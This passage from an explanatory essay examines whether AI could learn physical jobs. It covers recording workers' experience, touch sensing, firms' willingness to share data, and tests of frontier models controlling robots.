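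AI would develop such methods mostly on digital tasks, so the methods would have to carry over to physical tasks. The essay distinguishes a trained model from its training method. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. Today's standard network design began as a design for text and now also processes images and sound and controls robots. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, yet people use it for abstract mathematics.

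These examples are good evidence that a learning method can work across domains, but weaker evidence that it stays efficient in a new one. Chess and Go have exact rules and automatic scores, which household chores lack. The standard network design works for robots, but Xiaomi still used over 100,000 hours of recordings with it. Humans went in the opposite direction, from physical life to abstract work, so their learning does not show that a method developed on digital tasks would work as well on physical ones.

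Forethought's plan allows for this uncertainty. Researchers would develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, then try it on a few physical tasks, and repeat the process. AI companies could measure whether the method carries over to new tasks, which did not happen in evolution. The physical tests would take time, but far less than collecting data for every job.

The evidence from current models is mixed. Berman and colleagues asked models to plan a robot's whole route through a simulated L-shaped hallway from a map, with no camera. Claude Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, but on a longer course it never succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. Epoch AI also found that models struggle to learn from experience in a complex board game. Forethought's prediction is about future systems, so these results do not refute it, but they show how much in-context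 learning still has to improve.

### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Even an efficient learner needs something to learn from. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce 300 years of experience within four months. The arithmetic is simple:

$$1{,}000 \times \tfrac{4}{12} \approx 333 \text{ years}.$$

At 40 hours a week, these years of working life come to about 690,000 hours, more than the half a million that Generalist had when it introduced GEN-1. Covering 1,000 different jobs would take a million people and produce 690 million hours, not far below the 877 million in Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap. JD.com already plans to enlist 600,000 people, so a million workers is not an absurd number. At the $5 to $20 an hour that egocentric video workers earn, each job would cost about $3.5 million to $14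 million in wages.

Whether this is enough depends on how much data the AI system needs to learn. Three hundred years is a hundred times as long as a three-year apprenticeship, so a system could need a hundred times as much experience as an apprentice and still learn the job. Today's methods may need thousands of times as much data as a person, or more, so three hundred years could fall far short. The estimate therefore doesn't show that data would be plentiful unless the software explosion has already produced better learning methods.

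Four months is also too short to record some kinds of experience. A thousand farmers who start recording in March will film a lot of sowing but no autumn harvest, and will not learn which fields did well. A robot would probably also need supervised practice, because recordings of experts do not cover its own mistakes.

Head cameras also do not record force or touch, and robots may lack the hardware to use that information even if it were available. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* mentions one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another with 94, while the skin of a human hand has about 17,000. According to the article, improvements to current hardware will probably make some valuable tasks possible, but automating all physical work would require much better hardware.

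Some tasks need less touch sensing than expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he thought turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras and more demonstrations. But the company's success rate across these challenges averaged about 52%, and the robot that turned a key may have learned to handle only those particular locks. The demonstrations came from people teleoperating the robot, so the results do not show that footage from a worker's head camera would have been enough.

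### Would companies share their data?

Forethought is less sure that companies would agree to share recordings of their work. Many firms have an advantage because they know how to do something their competitors do not. An AI company that learned this from the recordings could sell the knowledge to everyone else.

The essay argues that an AI company could pay a firm more for its data than the firm would ever have earned by keeping it. But it also describes a case in which the deal fails even though everyone could gain. Suppose three companies each supply one ingredient of a sandwich and make a profit of $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third company controls the one scarce ingredient and takes $4, leaving the two sellers to share $1, half their earlier combined profit. If all three sell and split the $9 equally,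 each gets $3, so any one of them could do better by holding out for $4.

Forethought considers exclusive deals more likely to work. An AI company would train a model on one firm's data and let only that firm use the model. The firm would keep its advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than from all firms' data combined. Forethought also expects some resistance from employees who do not want to train their replacements, and legal delays in heavily regulated industries.

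Secrecy is a smaller problem for many physical jobs. Household chores such as loading a dishwasher involve no trade secrets, and Micro1 already pays thousands of people to film their housework. Secrecy is more likely to cause delays where the work is both skilled and confidential, as in a chip factory. Forethought guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

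### Could general-purpose models take over robotics?

Forethought's argument depends on a new way of learning. In a blog post, Amelia Michael suggests that *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose language and multimodal models, might improve robots sooner in other ways. Robotics currently depends little on these models. Physical Intelligence's π0 used a vision-language model with only three billion parameters to interpret instructions and images. Once a robot can recognise a cup, understanding language and images better does not necessarily help it pick the cup up.

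Michael thinks this could change once frontier models pass some threshold of ability. They might control robots themselves, or direct smaller policies that handle the movements. They might also build much more realistic simulations, work out robot actions from existing video, or invent better training methods. In any of these cases, a scaling law fitted to current robot training methods would underestimate how fast robots could improve.

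Berman and colleagues tested the first of these routes, mostly in simulation:

| How the model controlled the robot | Result |
|---|---|
| Moving an arm directly in kitchen tasks | 0% to 5.5% success |
| Moving the arm with a tool that names the object at a chosen point and gives its distance | Success on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Supervising a trained policy on tasks it knew | Worse than the policy alone, for every model |
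| Supervising the policy on three tasks it could not do | Some success with the strongest models |
| Making a collapsed humanoid stand up | No success |

The models are improving quickly. On the team's overall score, Claude Opus 4 got 0.115 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview got 0.389. Results depend heavily on the tools a model can use, so testing a model on its own may underestimate what it could do with a good robot policy. But when supervising a policy on familiar tasks, Claude Mythos Preview did worse than some older models because it too often replaced the policy's good movements with its own.

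The models were also too slow to control a legged robot directly. The robot needs about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce one only every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the team paused the simulation while the models generated each command. In the real world, the robot would have fallen over. A model can avoid this problem by giving occasional instructions to a faster policy, but someone still has to train that policy. Physical tests also exposed basic errors in perception. One model steered a four-legged robot into a trash can it had detected but judged to be out of the way, and the robot dragged the can for a couple of metres.

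Some of the information robots need may not be in any existing data, which would limit Michael's suggestions for better simulation and video analysis. No amount of reasoning about a video can recover exactly how hard someone squeezed a glass if a lighter or firmer grip would look the same. She accepts that frontier models may not be able to get enough data for robots without new collection, including teleoperation. She also notes that AI coding agents have not yet dramatically sped up robotics, although they are already very useful in neighbouring fields.

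A capable model might still reduce how much data people have to collect. OpenAI used measurements of the hardware instead of demonstrations for its Rubik's cube hand. If AI could choose the right measurements for thousands of objects, a few hours of experiments might replace many more hours of demonstrations. Nobody has yet shown this for wet plates, cloth or food.

### Robots, the economy and AI research

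A lack of interaction data would slow robotics most directly, since a robot cannot do a job until its policy can handle the objects and people involved. Automation of the wider economy would slow unevenly. Cooking and care work would take longer to automate than many common office tasks, which developers can already teach AI through expert examples and practice on computers. Some office work could face the same shortage, though, because it depends on skills that leave few records, such as judging when a client is about to walk away.

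Automating physical work also requires building the robots to do it, and Forethought's guess of one year covers only how soon AI could learn most work. Denain and Rivière estimate that robot production would take years to build up even after a surge in demand. People would therefore still do much of the world's manual work for some time after AI had learned how to do it.

AI research mostly takes place on computers, so it could speed up even while robots still struggle to handle objects such as cutlery. But it faces a shortage of expert knowledge. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training exercises for AI developers, told Transformer that a lack of human experts heavily limits this work. For exercises that teach models to resist malicious instructions, he needs skilled attackers, who are in limited supply.

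The need for physical work could still slow AI research by limiting the supply of chips. Forethought says that a shortage of computing power could very plausibly prevent a software explosion, because some new techniques may help only in larger training runs. Adding computing power requires making more chips, which takes skills that AI has not learned. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, it would take months to record enough data to begin training, and the first attempt would fail. He expects many such delays to lengthen the transition by several years.
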